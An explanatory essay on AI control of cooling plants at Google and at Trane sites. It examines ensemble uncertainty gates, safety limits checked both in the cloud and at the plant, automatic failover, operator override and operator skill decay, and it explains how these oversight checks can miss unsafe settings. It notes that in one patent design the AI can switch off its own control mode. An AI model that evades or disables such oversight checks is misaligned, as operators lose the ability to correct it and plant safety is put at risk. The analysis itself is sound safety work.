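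Networks in an ensemble often disagree about inputs unlike their training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble was generally much less certain about the letters, as a safety gate would require, but the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. An unfamiliar fault in a cooling plant could similarly produce readings that look normal.

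Networks can share an error even in fairly familiar conditions. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash. As in the Trane trials, the networks differed only in their random starting numbers and the order of the data. Chavare trained them on 85 simulated crashes and tested them on five more from the same set of designs.

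A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain the correct value about 95% of the time. For the point on the beam that Chavare tracked, it did so only 42% of the time on average, and 5% in the worst run. Nine of the ten networks in the ensemble had learned almost the same thing, including the same error. The tenth had trained badly, and in three of the runs its odd predictions widened the range enough to contain the correct value between 65% and 67% of the time.

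Chavare's study is small, and its networks' predictions were fairly accurate, with an average error of about 3%. A shared error of that size might be harmless in a plant running well within its limits, but it could matter near a limit, and it would not show up as disagreement between the networks.

A model is likely to make larger errors when it predicts for conditions outside its records. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested this on seven engineering datasets. In one, the model learned a power plant's output from the cooler three-quarters of the recorded hours and had to predict it for the hottest quarter. In another, it learned to correct an air-quality sensor using data from before December, then had to correct it through the winter.

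The method produced ranges that were supposed to contain the correct value 95% of the time. For an ensemble of five networks, the average results were:

| Test conditions | Share of correct values inside the range |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as the training data | 96% |
| Conditions that overlap with the training data but lean towards one extreme | 91% |
| Conditions with little or no counterpart in the training data | 60% |

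The share was below the middle figure in some conditions, falling to 81% in the worst group. For the air-quality sensor, the ensemble's ranges contained the correct value in 77% to 84% of hours in each month from December to March. The figure had been at least 93% on held-out data from before December, so a test in autumn would have given no warning. These networks also predicted how much the results would vary, unlike those in the Trane trials, so a gate that relies on disagreement alone could do worse.

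Lawal and colleagues explain how networks can make similar predictions outside the range of their training data. Their networks use rectified linear units, a common building block that the selection patent also mentions. Outside the training range, such a network's predictions continue in straight lines. If the networks' lines have similar slopes, their predictions stay close together even when the real relationship curves away.

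The power of a cooling-tower fan, for example, rises with roughly the cube of its speed. If the records include no fan speeds above 70%, a straight line that continues the trend from that point predicts 78% of full power at full speed, when the true figure is 100%. Ten networks could all make this mistake, and their predictions would barely differ.

The 60% figure allows a rough estimate of the possible effect on the filter. If the errors follow a bell curve, ranges that should contain 95% of the correct values but contain only 60% are less than half as wide as they should be. With α = 1, an action that only just passed the filter would then break the limit about one time in three, compared with one in six if the disagreement were an accurate measure of the error.

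Lawal and colleagues also found that, even in the hardest tests, the networks tended to disagree more when their errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. However, the disagreement didn't increase enough to reflect the size of the errors. This makes it better for comparing two actions than for deciding whether one action is safe. The energy penalty is mainly used to compare actions, and a mistake there wastes some electricity. The safety filter needs the size of the disagreement to be right, which is where the ensemble did badly.

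Most days in a working plant are easier than these hardest tests, so the 91% result is probably a better guide to them. The Trane controller retrained every day and mostly considered settings close to the current ones, and Google kept its system within a narrow operating range. But the first severe heatwave, or the loss of a large machine, could take a plant well outside the conditions in its records, and reliable cooling matters most at such times.

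Another method in the same study compares new conditions with the training data and gives no range when they are too different. In the hardest tests, it gave no range 85% of the time, and the ranges it did give were usually reliable. A cooling controller built this way would often have to return the plant to rule-based control, which would be safer but would save less energy.

Operators could check without new equipment whether the disagreement is a large enough margin. The controller predicts the highest temperature for the next 15 minutes, and the sensors then record the actual highest temperature. Counting how often the reading exceeds the prediction plus the disagreement would show whether the margin is adequate in the conditions seen so far. Neither Google nor Luo and colleagues have published such a count. The Trane trials were also too short to compare versions of the controller with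 and without individual features, so they can't show how much the uncertainty gate contributed.

### Models that ignored the actions

The gate fails completely if the networks' predictions don't depend on the proposed settings, as happened with the early Trane models after training on rule-based records. Every candidate then gets the same prediction and the same disagreement. In the worked example, A, B and C might all come out at 44.2 ± 0.2°F and 500 ± 10 kW. The filter would pass all of them or none, and their energy scores would be tied. The small disagreement would look like confidence, even though the networks had not learned how the settings affect the results.

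Records from rule-based control can also hide the effect of settings that do change. If the rules always start a second pump when the load rises, then pumps, load and energy use all increase together in the records, and a network trained on them cannot isolate how much of the extra energy is due to the pump. Even after other improvements, the Trane model could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power.

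Each sensitivity test that Luo and colleagues wrote to find such gaps had four steps. They:

1. chose a known relationship, such as the effect of running another chiller
2. estimated its size from records made under similar conditions, for example with the wet-bulb temperature between 55 and 60°F
3. took a single record, changed one setting and left everything else the same
4. compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected

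One test started from a record with the chiller setpoint at 42°F. It moved the setpoint half a degree up or down and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the right percentage.

The team then combined the results into one number, where lower is better:

test score = average of (|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change)

Dividing by a typical size puts temperatures, flows and power on a common scale. For most relationships, the team based the typical size on the variation in the records. For energy use, they set it by hand, because most of that variation came from the weather. They would accept a model with a larger ordinary prediction error if it did better on these tests, because a controller has to predict the effects of its own settings.

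The scores improved when the team chose the inputs more carefully. For each group of predictions, they started with the settings that directly affected the result, then added a few measurements that were useful for prediction but unlikely to mask the effect of those settings. This also limited the uncertainty gate, because an unusual value in any of the 126 measurements left out could not make the networks disagree.

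The model finally learned about the condenser pumps when the team trained it only on data from periods of AI control. But that dataset is smaller and grows by only about 10,000 examples a month, so it may leave out weather that the plant has experienced only under rule-based control. The networks' predictions for such weather would be less reliable.

The tests cover only relationships that engineers already know, but some of the energy savings come from combinations that nobody had thought to try. Each test changes one setting at a time, and a good average can hide a relationship that the model gets badly wrong. The tests also check the predictions but not the disagreement, so a model could pass every test and still give the safety filter too small a margin.

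## Safety limits checked in the cloud and again at the plant

A margin for uncertainty can keep the water below 45°F only if someone has given the software that limit. Gamble and Gao report that Google's data-centre operators wrote the list of safety limits that the cloud software uses to vet the AI's settings. The local controller then checks the settings it receives against its own limits before applying them. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification.

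Gamble and Gao don't make it entirely clear when the cloud check happens. In one passage, the software vets the settings after the AI has computed the best ones. In another, the AI looks for the lowest energy use among settings that already satisfy the limits. Checking the limits first is more practical, because the software can then pick the next-best candidate whenever one fails. If it checked only the best candidate and that one failed, it would have to search again or send nothing. Evans and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both describe systems that check the limits first.

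### Limits on settings and limits on results

The controller in the Trane trials had to respect two kinds of limit. An action constraint applies to the settings themselves. Luo and colleagues give the example

a<sub>1</sub> ≤ 42

where a<sub>1</sub> is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. The software can compare the number with 42 before sending it, so it can guarantee that it never asks for a higher one.

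An observation constraint applies to what the plant does afterwards. Their example is

max(θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ 45

where each θ is a reading from the same temperature sensor, taken at one of the next T steps. Those readings don't exist yet when the software has to decide. It can only predict them, so the limit holds only if the prediction is right, or wrong by less than the margin for uncertainty.

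An action constraint also guarantees only the setpoint sent to the equipment, not the resulting water temperature. In the Trane trials, the sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the water had an upper limit of 45°F. When that happened, a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that measured 43°F in the pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water in the pipe to 45°F. Capping the setpoint at 45°F would have blocked this permissible action. If the chiller's sensor had instead read 2°F lower than the pipe's, the same cap would have allowed 47°F water into the pipe.

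Some limits apply over periods too long to predict usefully. The chillers at the Trane sites had to share the running time in certain proportions over several weeks, which depended on the order in which they switched on and off. Letting the AI choose that order would have required a model that predicted weeks ahead, so Luo and colleagues left the order out of the AI's control and gave up any energy a better order might have saved.

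### The acceptance tests at the plant

Gao and colleagues describe several tests that a local controller could run before accepting settings from the AI. The simplest checks that each setting is within a range engineers have fixed in advance. In their example, a plant may run at most 10 cooling towers. If 10 are already running, the controller rejects an instruction from the AI to start another.

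It refuses the whole set of settings, including those that were within range. In the Trane trials, the building's own system could instead modify an action and pass it on. Modifying an action keeps the AI in control, but it can create a combination of settings that the neural networks never scored. For example, if the system reduces the number of towers from 11 to 10, the water flow chosen for 11 may no longer be suitable.

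A range test is less strict when the range is wide. At one Trane site, the AI could set the cooling-tower water temperature anywhere from 40 to 100°F. A local test with the same range would reject a garbled value, such as 680 in place of 68, but would accept almost anything a faulty model was likely to output.

A malfunctioning model may produce erratic settings that all lie within the permitted range. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest two further tests, in which the controller calculates each setting's recent rate of change or its variance, a measure of how widely recent values spread around their average. If the result passes a threshold, the controller treats the AI's predictions as unstable.

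They don't give any thresholds. The following example uses invented ones, which allow a change of at most 3°F between decisions and a variance of at most 4:

| Pattern | Six successive setpoints (°F) | Largest change | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 66, 66, 66, 66, 66, 70 | 4.0 | 2.2 | Fails on rate of change |
| Steady drift | 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 | 2.0 | 11.7 | Fails on variance |
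| Small swings | 64, 66.5, 64, 66.5, 64, 66.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | Passes both |

The two tests catch different patterns, and neither measures danger directly. The steady drift could be a sensible response to a warm morning. The small swings pass even though they would make the tower fans speed up and slow down every five minutes. Stricter thresholds would catch the swings but also stop more of the changes that save energy. Gao and colleagues also mention checking for "simply incorrect" predictions but don't explain how a controller would recognise them.

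In the last test, the controller checks the plant rather than the proposed settings, comparing each sensor's current reading with an acceptable range. If a temperature is already above its threshold, for example, the controller classifies the plant as unsafe for direct AI control and rejects any settings the AI has proposed. This precaution is sensible because an overheating plant is likely to be outside the conditions in the networks' training data.

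When a test fails, the controller may hold the equipment at the last known good settings and then move to those of the default control system, which is usually rule-based. The plant also returns to default control if the AI sends nothing for a long time.

None of these tests predicts what the proposed settings will do. Suppose the supply water must stay below 45°F and is now at 43°F. The networks in the cloud predict that a combination of settings will produce a peak of 44.5°F, but the true peak will be 46°F. The local controller accepts the combination because each setting is within its range, none has changed much, and every sensor reads normally. With these tests, the plant can recheck the action constraints, but only the cloud checks the observation constraints before the settings take effect.

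A local controller with its own prediction model could close this gap. That would fit one passage in which Gao and colleagues define safe settings by how the plant will operate once it adopts them. But they don't describe such a model, and every specific test they give for the plant uses past settings, proposed settings or current readings.

### Which tests Google used

A patent filing doesn't show which of these tests Google installed. Gao and colleagues present most of them as additions or alternatives to one another. Their description ends with a warning, common in patents, that the details don't limit the invention and that some features can be combined differently or left out.

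The US patent office granted Gao and colleagues the patent in November 2023. The patent's claims are just as flexible. The main claim covers a control system that adopts the AI's settings if it determines that they won't make the facility unstable, and switches to default control if it determines that they will. The tests for range, rate of change, variance and sensor readings appear in separate, narrower claims, so a company could use the patented method without using any particular one of these tests.

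Gamble and Gao confirm only that the local system had its own limits and checked the AI's instructions against them. They probably mean a range test, the simplest way to compare an instruction with a limit. Whether the local system also looked for erratic settings is not public.

### A narrower range for the AI

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Gamble and Gao don't specify which settings Google restricted, how tightly, or how much this reduced the savings.

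Narrow safety limits can reduce energy savings because the best settings can be some way from the usual ones. In one group of records from the Trane trials with similar weather and load, rule-based control always used the same condenser-water setpoint, while the AI chose lower setpoints on average. Power use for the whole plant was also lower at the lower setpoints. If engineers had kept the AI within a degree or so of the usual setpoint, it would have lost much of that saving.

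Google's range must have been wide enough for the AI to depart from what operators already did. Fuenffinger, the operator quoted in the announcement, was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal.

Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This would make the predictions less reliable at first, because the AI would have little data on the newly permitted settings. Widening the range in small steps, with time to collect data after each, would reduce the risk. But the announcement describes no test that the AI had to pass before operators widened the range, so "matured" could mean anything from a year without incidents to a formal review.

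It is also unclear whether Google ever widened the limits. In Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a podcast episode from early 2025, Pellerzi, a Google engineer, recalls that Google had used machine learning to run its cooling plants for several years, but he doesn't discuss the limits. From memory, he puts the savings at between 15% and 40%. Google published the same two percentages for the 2016 recommendation system, so his figures aren't evidence that a wider range has since saved more energy.

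### Putting the limits into numbers

Both checks depend on people writing down the right limits, and the Trane trials showed how difficult that is. The AI had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily judge whether a given situation broke a rule, but found it hard to list every rule in advance.

The managers had never needed a written list of safety limits. Rule-based control takes a plant through a fairly small number of familiar states, so an unwritten rule may never come up. Software that searches 100,000 combinations for the one that uses the least energy may find one that any manager would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The list also had to cover two modes of operation, because free cooling has different limits from cooling with the compressors on.

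Some limits were complicated in themselves. One had this form:

t<sub>1</sub> ≤ min(h<sub>3</sub>, 3 + max(h<sub>1</sub>, min(l<sub>1</sub>, l<sub>1</sub> + (h<sub>1</sub> − l<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (h<sub>2</sub> − l<sub>2</sub>) × (o<sub>1</sub> − l<sub>2</sub>))))

Here t<sub>1</sub> is a measured temperature. The other letters are either measurements or values chosen by the facility manager, and some of them may change over time. Luo and colleagues don't explain the purpose of the formula, but it looks like a limit that changes with the weather.

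Suppose o<sub>1</sub> is the outdoor temperature and t<sub>1</sub> is the temperature of the chilled water. The manager wants a target of 48°F when it is 50°F outside, falling steadily to 42°F when it is 80°F outside. The water may be up to 3°F above the target but never above 50°F. That makes l<sub>1</sub> = 48, l<sub>2</sub> = 50, h<sub>1</sub> = 42, h<sub>2</sub> = 80 and h<sub>3</sub> = 50. On a day when it is 65°F outside, the calculation runs as follows:

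1. The target falls by 6°F over a 30°F rise outdoors, or 0.2°F per degree. At 65°F it is 48 − 0.2 × 15 = 45°F.
2. The inner minimum and the maximum keep the target between 42 and 48°F. It is already in that range, so it stays at 45°F.
3. Adding the 3°F tolerance gives 48°F.
4. The outer minimum compares this with the ceiling of 50°F and keeps the lower figure, so the limit is 48°F.

At 90°F outside, the limit would be 45°F. If someone entered the 42 and the 48 the wrong way round, the formula would give a believable limit of 50°F in all weather. On a 90°F day, the software would then accept water 5°F warmer than the manager intended, and no error message would appear.

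A mistake with units can also go unnoticed. When Luo and colleagues inspected the data from the first building, they found sensors whose units differed from those of the limits. If an upper limit of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) passes the check even though it is too warm. The team turned the problems it found into a checklist, which made inspecting the second building much quicker.

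### Limits that were too strict

Limits that make sense separately can rule out every possible action when combined. Suppose a plant must run at least two condenser pumps, each pump must carry at least 800 gallons per minute, and the total flow must not exceed 1,500. Two pumps need at least 1,600, so no action satisfies all three limits. A manager who changes one of these numbers may create such a conflict without noticing.

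Luo and colleagues discovered conflicts between safety limits when their software sometimes produced no action. Each time, they found that the filters had removed every candidate action. They identified the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to fix them. Such a conflict wastes energy but is fairly safe, because the plant goes back to rule-based control.

The team found other overly strict limits by comparing the AI's decisions with those of rule-based control. Several times, rule-based control had taken actions that the AI would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. The team and Trane relaxed those limits. Some observation constraints also needed correcting because they were so tight that both controllers broke them.

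It is reasonable to question a limit that the old controller regularly breaks without harm, but the controller may have broken it only under certain conditions, such as with an extra pump running. The AI could reach the same value without that pump, and the plant's history would not show whether that was safe.

Both ways of finding errors work best on limits that are too strict, because these lead to empty lists or lost savings. If a limit is missing, the AI keeps running and may even save more energy, so someone has to notice that an action looks wrong. The regular comparisons with rule-based control gave engineers a chance to do so. But a strange-looking action is weak evidence of a missing limit, since the operators in Iowa had also thought the 2016 system's advice was wrong, and it lowered their energy use.

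### What a second check adds

Gamble and Gao call the plant's check redundant, meaning that it backs up the one in the cloud. A backup is most useful when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the original check. Gamble and Gao don't say who wrote the plant's limits, but they write that the check keeps operators in full control of the boundaries, which suggests that the operators set or approved those limits too. The overlap is clearer in the Trane trials, where Trane helped to write the AI's limits and also supplied the building management systems, whose own safety checks formed the second layer.

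A second check helps less when both checks miss the same unsafe actions. Suppose each check misses one unsafe action in 100. If the misses are independent, one unsafe action in 10,000 gets past both. If half of each check's misses come from limits that are absent from both lists, about one in 200 gets past both, or 50 times as many.

Checking the limits twice would be useful even if the two lists were identical, because the checks run on different software in different places. The plant's check can stop a bad setting caused by a bug in the cloud, a transmission fault or a poorly retrained model, as long as the setting breaks a limit on the plant's list. A range check is also simple enough for engineers to test with values just inside and just outside every limit, whereas nobody can test a neural network's predictions in every possible state of the plant. If a pump is out for repair, operators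 at the plant could lower the permitted number of pumps without waiting for a change to the cloud software.

These benefits depend on the local software staying correct. During the Trane trials, engineers made several improvements to the controller that read the AI's actions and sent commands to the equipment. Any change to such software can introduce a fault, so the local tests need repeating each time.

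A second list also can't contain a limit that nobody has thought of. If no one knows that a certain combination of flow and valve position damages a pipe, neither check will stop it, and each value may be within its own allowed range. Engineers could make the lists less alike by basing the plant's limits on manufacturers' ratings and past breakdowns, or by having someone who hasn't seen the cloud list write them.

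Some of the plant's limits probably had a separate origin, because Google's data centres already had operating limits when the AI began giving advice in 2016. If the local controller kept those limits in 2018, they had already been in use for years. But rule-based control ran the plant for most of that time, and it rarely produced the unusual combinations of settings that an AI might choose.

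## Automatic failover and operator override

Settings that pass both checks can still cause a plant to exceed a limit, because the checks rely on predictions and on lists that people wrote. Google's remaining safeguards take control away from the AI when something goes wrong and return the plant to its hand-written rules.

### What ends AI control

Gamble and Gao describe two ways for the plant to leave AI control. The system fails over automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit, and operators can take the plant back at any time. The integration application and the 2022 paper on the Trane trials give further reasons:

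| Reason for leaving AI control | Google's announcement | Integration application | Trane trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant breaks a limit | Failover to a "neutral state" | Default control if a sensor reading is out of range | Rule-based control if the violation exceeds a tolerance |
| The cloud stops communicating | No rule given | Default control after a set time | No rule given |
| The AI has no permitted action | No rule given | No rule given | Rule-based control |
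| Equipment fails | No rule given | Default control | No rule given |
| A person decides to stop | Exit at any time | An operator turns off machine-learning mode | Trane or the AI's developers turn off the AI |

In the design Gao and colleagues describe, the AI system can turn off machine-learning mode itself. The controller may also leave that mode if it loses contact with other controllers or machines in the plant.

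Failover that begins after a limit is broken cannot prevent the violation, so its value depends on how far the limit is from real harm. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F, failover begins at 46°F, and the servers are at risk at 55°F. A bad setting warms the water by 0.3°F a minute. If the controller takes a reading every five minutes, the water could reach 47.5°F before failover begins. If the rules then start a chiller that needs ten minutes to take effect, the water peaks at about 50.5°F, which is still safe. If the water warmed by 0.8°F a minute, it could reach 58°F, which would put the servers at risk.

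These numbers are invented, and Google has not published its own. Gamble and Gao call their monitoring continuous but don't say how often it takes readings, or whether it runs in the cloud or at the plant, where it would keep working if the connection failed.

The time limit for lost communication involves a similar trade-off. With a decision every five minutes, a limit of six minutes would end AI control almost every time a message went missing. A limit of 30 minutes could leave the plant on old settings for six cycles while the weather and the load changed. The optional heartbeat helps the controller distinguish a broken connection from a late decision, but software could keep sending a heartbeat after the part that chooses the settings had frozen. After a timeout, the controller may turn off machine-learning mode, which would prevent the AI from resuming control even when the connection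 returned.

Conflicting limits, a bug or very hot weather could leave the Trane controller with no candidate actions. In very hot weather, when the chillers are close to full capacity, every candidate's predicted temperature may exceed the limit once the software adds the margin for uncertainty. The rule-based controls would then take over on one of the hardest days of the year, with no more cooling capacity than the AI had.

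### The neutral state

Gamble and Gao don't define "neutral state". They list it separately from the backup rules, so it may be a short stage before rule-based control takes over. Gao and colleagues describe a hold at the last known good settings, which would fit this reading. But the term could also mean a fixed set of cautious settings, or rule-based control itself.

Holding the last good settings makes sense if the AI sends a garbled value, because the plant was running normally a few minutes earlier. It is riskier if settings the controller has accepted are causing the problem. Suppose the AI turns off a chiller at 2:00, the local controller accepts the change, and the water passes its temperature limit at 2:20. If "good" means only that the settings passed the acceptance tests, the last good settings keep the chiller off, and holding them lets the water keep warming. The controller would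 need to return to the settings from before 2:00 or switch directly to the rules. Gao and colleagues don't explain how it would decide which settings were good.

### Smooth transfer

When the rules take over from the AI, they may require very different settings. Suppose the AI has set the cooling-tower water to 66°F and the rules require 75°F. An immediate switch would slow the tower fans sharply and change the conditions for every running chiller. Raising the setpoint by 1°F a minute would spread the change over nine minutes. Control engineers call this a bumpless transfer. Gamble and Gao don't say how Google's system makes the switch or how quickly.

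A gradual transfer does little harm if the connection drops while the plant is otherwise working normally, but it delays the remedy if the water is already too warm. Some changes can't be gradual, because a chiller is either on or off. If the AI had just stopped a chiller at a Trane site when the rules took over, the two-hour limit on switching might have conflicted with the need for more cooling.

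The AI's choices still affect the plant after the rules take over, because the rules start from the water temperatures and running machines the AI left. Luo and colleagues therefore excluded the first two hours after each handover to keep their energy comparison fair. That period doesn't show how long a plant needs to become safe again.

### Keeping the rules ready

In *The intelligent loop*, a briefing for Uptime Institute, Talib (2025) asks whether a cooling plant should depend on AI or be able to run safely, though less efficiently, without it. Google chose to keep its rule-based controller as a backup, which means maintaining a second controller that may hardly ever run.

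Fuenffinger, the Google operator, said in the announcement, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." The rules can even get worse if the plant changes and nobody updates them. After a year of AI control, operators might first learn that a rule is outdated when a failover goes badly.

The Trane trials largely avoided this problem. The team had tuned the rules beforehand, while preparing the buildings for AI. During the trials, the team alternated daily between the AI and the rules to compare their energy use. Each test lasted three months, apart from a pause at one site, so the plant switched between the two controllers dozens of times. Google has not disclosed how often its own plants ran on the rules after 2018.

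### The switch at the Trane sites

The rules controlled the Trane sites by default. When the AI was ready, it began sending settings, but the control system ignored them until the building's operator flipped a switch. The staff could therefore have examined the AI's proposals before any took effect.

Trane and the AI's developers could each turn the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its choices. After a manual stop, only Trane could turn it back on, by flipping the switch again. This made stopping the AI easier than restarting it, which is sensible because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only some energy. Luo and colleagues don't mention whether the AI also needed a manual restart after an automatic exit.

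If the AI breaks a limit, the rules correct it, and the AI then restarts automatically with the same faulty model, the plant may swing back and forth between AI and rule-based control. A manual restart gives someone a chance to find the cause first. In the Trane trials, the team discovered some faults in the sensor data only by watching the AI closely or by noticing that the building's system had "kicked out" the AI.

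In the design that Gao and colleagues describe, the local controller checks whether machine-learning mode is on before it processes the AI's settings. An operator can therefore switch off AI control even if the cloud software is faulty or unreachable.

Gamble and Gao write that a human override supersedes any action by the AI, but they don't explain whether an operator could change one setting and leave the rest to the AI. If an operator could, the AI would have to treat that value as fixed and choose the other settings around it, or the plant could run a combination that the networks had never evaluated. Leaving AI control altogether is simpler and avoids this problem.

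### What operators could see

Operators can use the override well only if they notice that something is wrong. Will Knight reported in MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* that a manager could watch the system work, see its confidence level for the changes it planned, and step in. Gamble and Gao don't mention a confidence display. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) also covers the handover, but it isn't independent confirmation because it relies on Knight's article.

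Knight doesn't describe the display in detail. It might have shown one confidence figure for the whole plant or one for each setting, and the confidence might have been about saving energy or about staying within the limits. The software had already removed the actions in which it had low confidence, so the display should nearly always have shown high confidence. If all the networks made the same mistake, the operator would still have seen high confidence in a bad setting.

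Predicted temperatures would be easier to check. If the display showed a predicted peak of 44°F and the water reached 46°F, the operator would know that the prediction was wrong, whatever the model's confidence. Talib recommends that AI tools also explain their outputs, for example with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. If an explanation showed that an outdoor temperature reading was the main reason for a change, the operator could check that sensor. Talib warns that without this kind of information, operators may restrict an AI to giving advice or turn it off.

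### The tornado watch

The AI's choices can be hard to judge. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System*, a two-sentence summary of a Data Center Knowledge article, gives one anecdote from a Google site in the American Midwest. During a tornado watch, the AI changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. On closer examination, the change was the right way to save energy in those conditions.

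The summary doesn't specify the settings or how long the examination took. In recommendation mode, the operators could have finished checking before anything changed, but here the new settings were already in place, and the AI would normally make another decision within five minutes. An operator who needed 20 minutes to understand the first change would have had several more to consider by then.

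Surprising choices were also part of the reason for using the AI. Gao told Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* that the AI had suggested reducing the flow of water that carries heat out of the cooling system, when conventional practice was to increase it. The physics explains how this could work:

heat removed ∝ water flow × rise in water temperature

A flow of 2,400 gallons per minute that warms by 10°F carries as much heat as 1,600 gallons per minute that warms by 15°F. If pump power follows the same cube law as fan power, the lower flow needs about 30% of the pump power. But if this is condenser water, it leaves the chiller 5°F warmer at the lower flow, which makes the compressor work harder. Whether the plant saves energy overall depends on the load, the weather and the machines, so an operator can't tell from the flow setting alone.

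When an operator can't tell in time whether a strange setting is harmful, whether to exit AI control immediately or let the AI continue depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unnecessary exit wastes $100 of electricity and keeping a harmful setting causes $100,000 of damage. Exiting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. By this reasoning, operators should exit AI control readily, even if most strange settings turn out to be good.

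Experience may make operators less willing to override the system. The operators in Iowa had doubted the 2016 system's advice and then seen it save energy, and the tornado-watch episode would have reinforced that lesson. Each time a strange setting proves right, operators have more reason to leave the next one alone, but this also makes them slower to react when a strange setting is dangerous.

The episode is also very weak evidence that the AI's unusual choices are usually right. If one in five were wrong, a single randomly picked choice would still turn out well 80% of the time. It would take about 60 randomly picked choices, all successful, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 were wrong. This example probably wasn't picked at random, because a surprising success makes a better trade-press story than an unnecessary override. The success was also in saving energy, and a setting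 can save energy while leaving the plant too little reserve for a storm.

### From approving changes to watching for mistakes

In recommendation mode, the plant kept its existing settings when an operator was busy or unsure, but under direct control, a bad change goes through unless someone stops it.

The mistakes an operator has to catch may also be very rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is harmful and gets past the automatic checks. At 288 decisions a day, that happens about once every five weeks at each plant. An operator who works five eight-hour shifts a week would be on duty for 480 decisions a week, and for a harmful one about once every five months. Most of the settings that looked odd to the operator would be harmless.

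Google argued that automation also reduced mistakes. In VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), Fuenffinger explains that it allowed finer, more frequent adjustments "while making fewer mistakes". This is plausible, since operators had been entering the values by hand. If they entered ten settings every 15 minutes and mistyped one in 1,000, they would make about one mistake a day, or about three if they entered the settings every five minutes.

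Fuenffinger gives no figures, though, and fewer typing errors don't necessarily mean fewer harmful settings. Automation also removes the operator's chance to notice that a value looks wrong while typing it in. And a faulty model can make the same mistake every five minutes, while a typing error usually affects one setting until someone corrects it.

Data-centre managers have become less confident that AI will reduce human error. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) reports that 40% of operators in the organisation's 2026 survey named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025. The briefing also raises concerns about how staff will perform as AI tools become more involved in operating decisions. In 2025, Uptime Institute gave AI control of data-centre equipment a trust rating of 35%. According to 01net's *Uptime Institute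 16th Annual 2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026), operators place more trust in AI that analyses sensor data or predicts maintenance needs than in AI that controls equipment.

These surveys record what managers expect and trust, but they don't measure whether operators lose skill or miss faults. Talib describes one way this could happen, warning that people may become less aware of a plant's condition when an opaque model makes the decisions. They would then know less about the plant when they had to take it over.

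Operators may lose less practice in cooling than in work that people used to do entirely by hand, because most cooling plants already ran on automatic rules before AI was introduced. But operators knew those rules and the conditions they usually produced. After months of AI control, they may have to take over a plant in an unfamiliar state and supervise rules they haven't seen at work for some time.

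Scheduling regular days on rule-based control would give the operators practice and test the backup. Doing this one day a month would reduce the energy savings by about a thirtieth, or roughly one percentage point for a system that improves cooling efficiency by 30%.

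## What Google has disclosed about results and failures

Google has published one set of results for the AI controlling cooling directly, and they concern energy. Gamble and Gao report that efficiency, measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling, was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and around 30% better nine months later. A plant that used to draw 0.6 kilowatts per ton would draw about 0.53 after the first improvement and 0.42 at the nine-month level.

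The figures come from a graph covering September 2017 to July 2018. One line, labelled trailing twelve-month performance, rises from about 12% to about 29%. The other shows the number of training examples rising from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao use the two lines to argue that such systems improve as they collect more data.

### A twelve-month average for a system less than a year old

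A trailing twelve-month average covers the year up to each date, which normally evens out the seasons. But the AI had been in direct control for less than a year, so the average must have either included months before direct control or covered less than twelve months. Gamble and Gao don't explain which, and the meaning of the rising line depends on it.

Suppose the average always covered a full year. The first value of 12% would then describe the year before the launch, perhaps because operators were already applying some of the AI's recommendations. If direct control saved a constant 36% from its first day, and each month counts equally, the average after nine months would be:

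(3 × 12% + 9 × 36%) ÷ 12 = 30%

The line would rise steadily even though the AI had not improved at all since the launch.

The average may instead have covered only the months under direct control. If the saving rose steadily from 12% to 48% over the nine months, it would average 30%. The AI would have improved a great deal, and its latest savings would be much higher than the headline figure. This reading fits Gamble and Gao's description of 12% as the saving at launch, but the average would include a winter without a full summer.

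The season matters because cooling takes less energy in cold weather. For example, a plant might draw 0.6 kilowatts per ton in summer and 0.4 in winter, for an average of 0.5 over the year. Comparing its winter figure with the yearly average would show a 20% improvement with no change in how the plant ran. Google may well have adjusted its baseline for the weather, as Gao did in his 2014 test, but it doesn't say so in the announcement.

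A historical baseline has other weaknesses. Between the two periods, Google could have cleaned heat exchangers, replaced pumps or filled a half-empty building with servers, and any of these would change the power needed per ton. The graph also combines several data centres without showing when each joined, so the average could have risen because a site with larger savings was added late. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the shaded band around the line shows variation between sites, between days or something else.

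Switching between the AI and the old rules at the same plant would have avoided most of these problems. Luo and colleagues did this in the Trane trials and measured savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites. The buildings and equipment differed from Google's, so the lower savings don't show that Google's figure is too high.

The growth in training data doesn't settle the question of learning either. The data grew by about 68 million examples in ten months, far too fast to have come from five-minute snapshots alone. Three plants could have produced the whole increase if each supplied one example every second. But readings taken a second apart are almost identical, so 300 of them contain little more information than one five-minute snapshot.

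Both lines also rise with time, as would the number of software updates or the operators' experience with the system. Google could have tested whether more data caused the improvement by alternating the early model with the latest one at the same plant, but Gamble and Gao report no such test.

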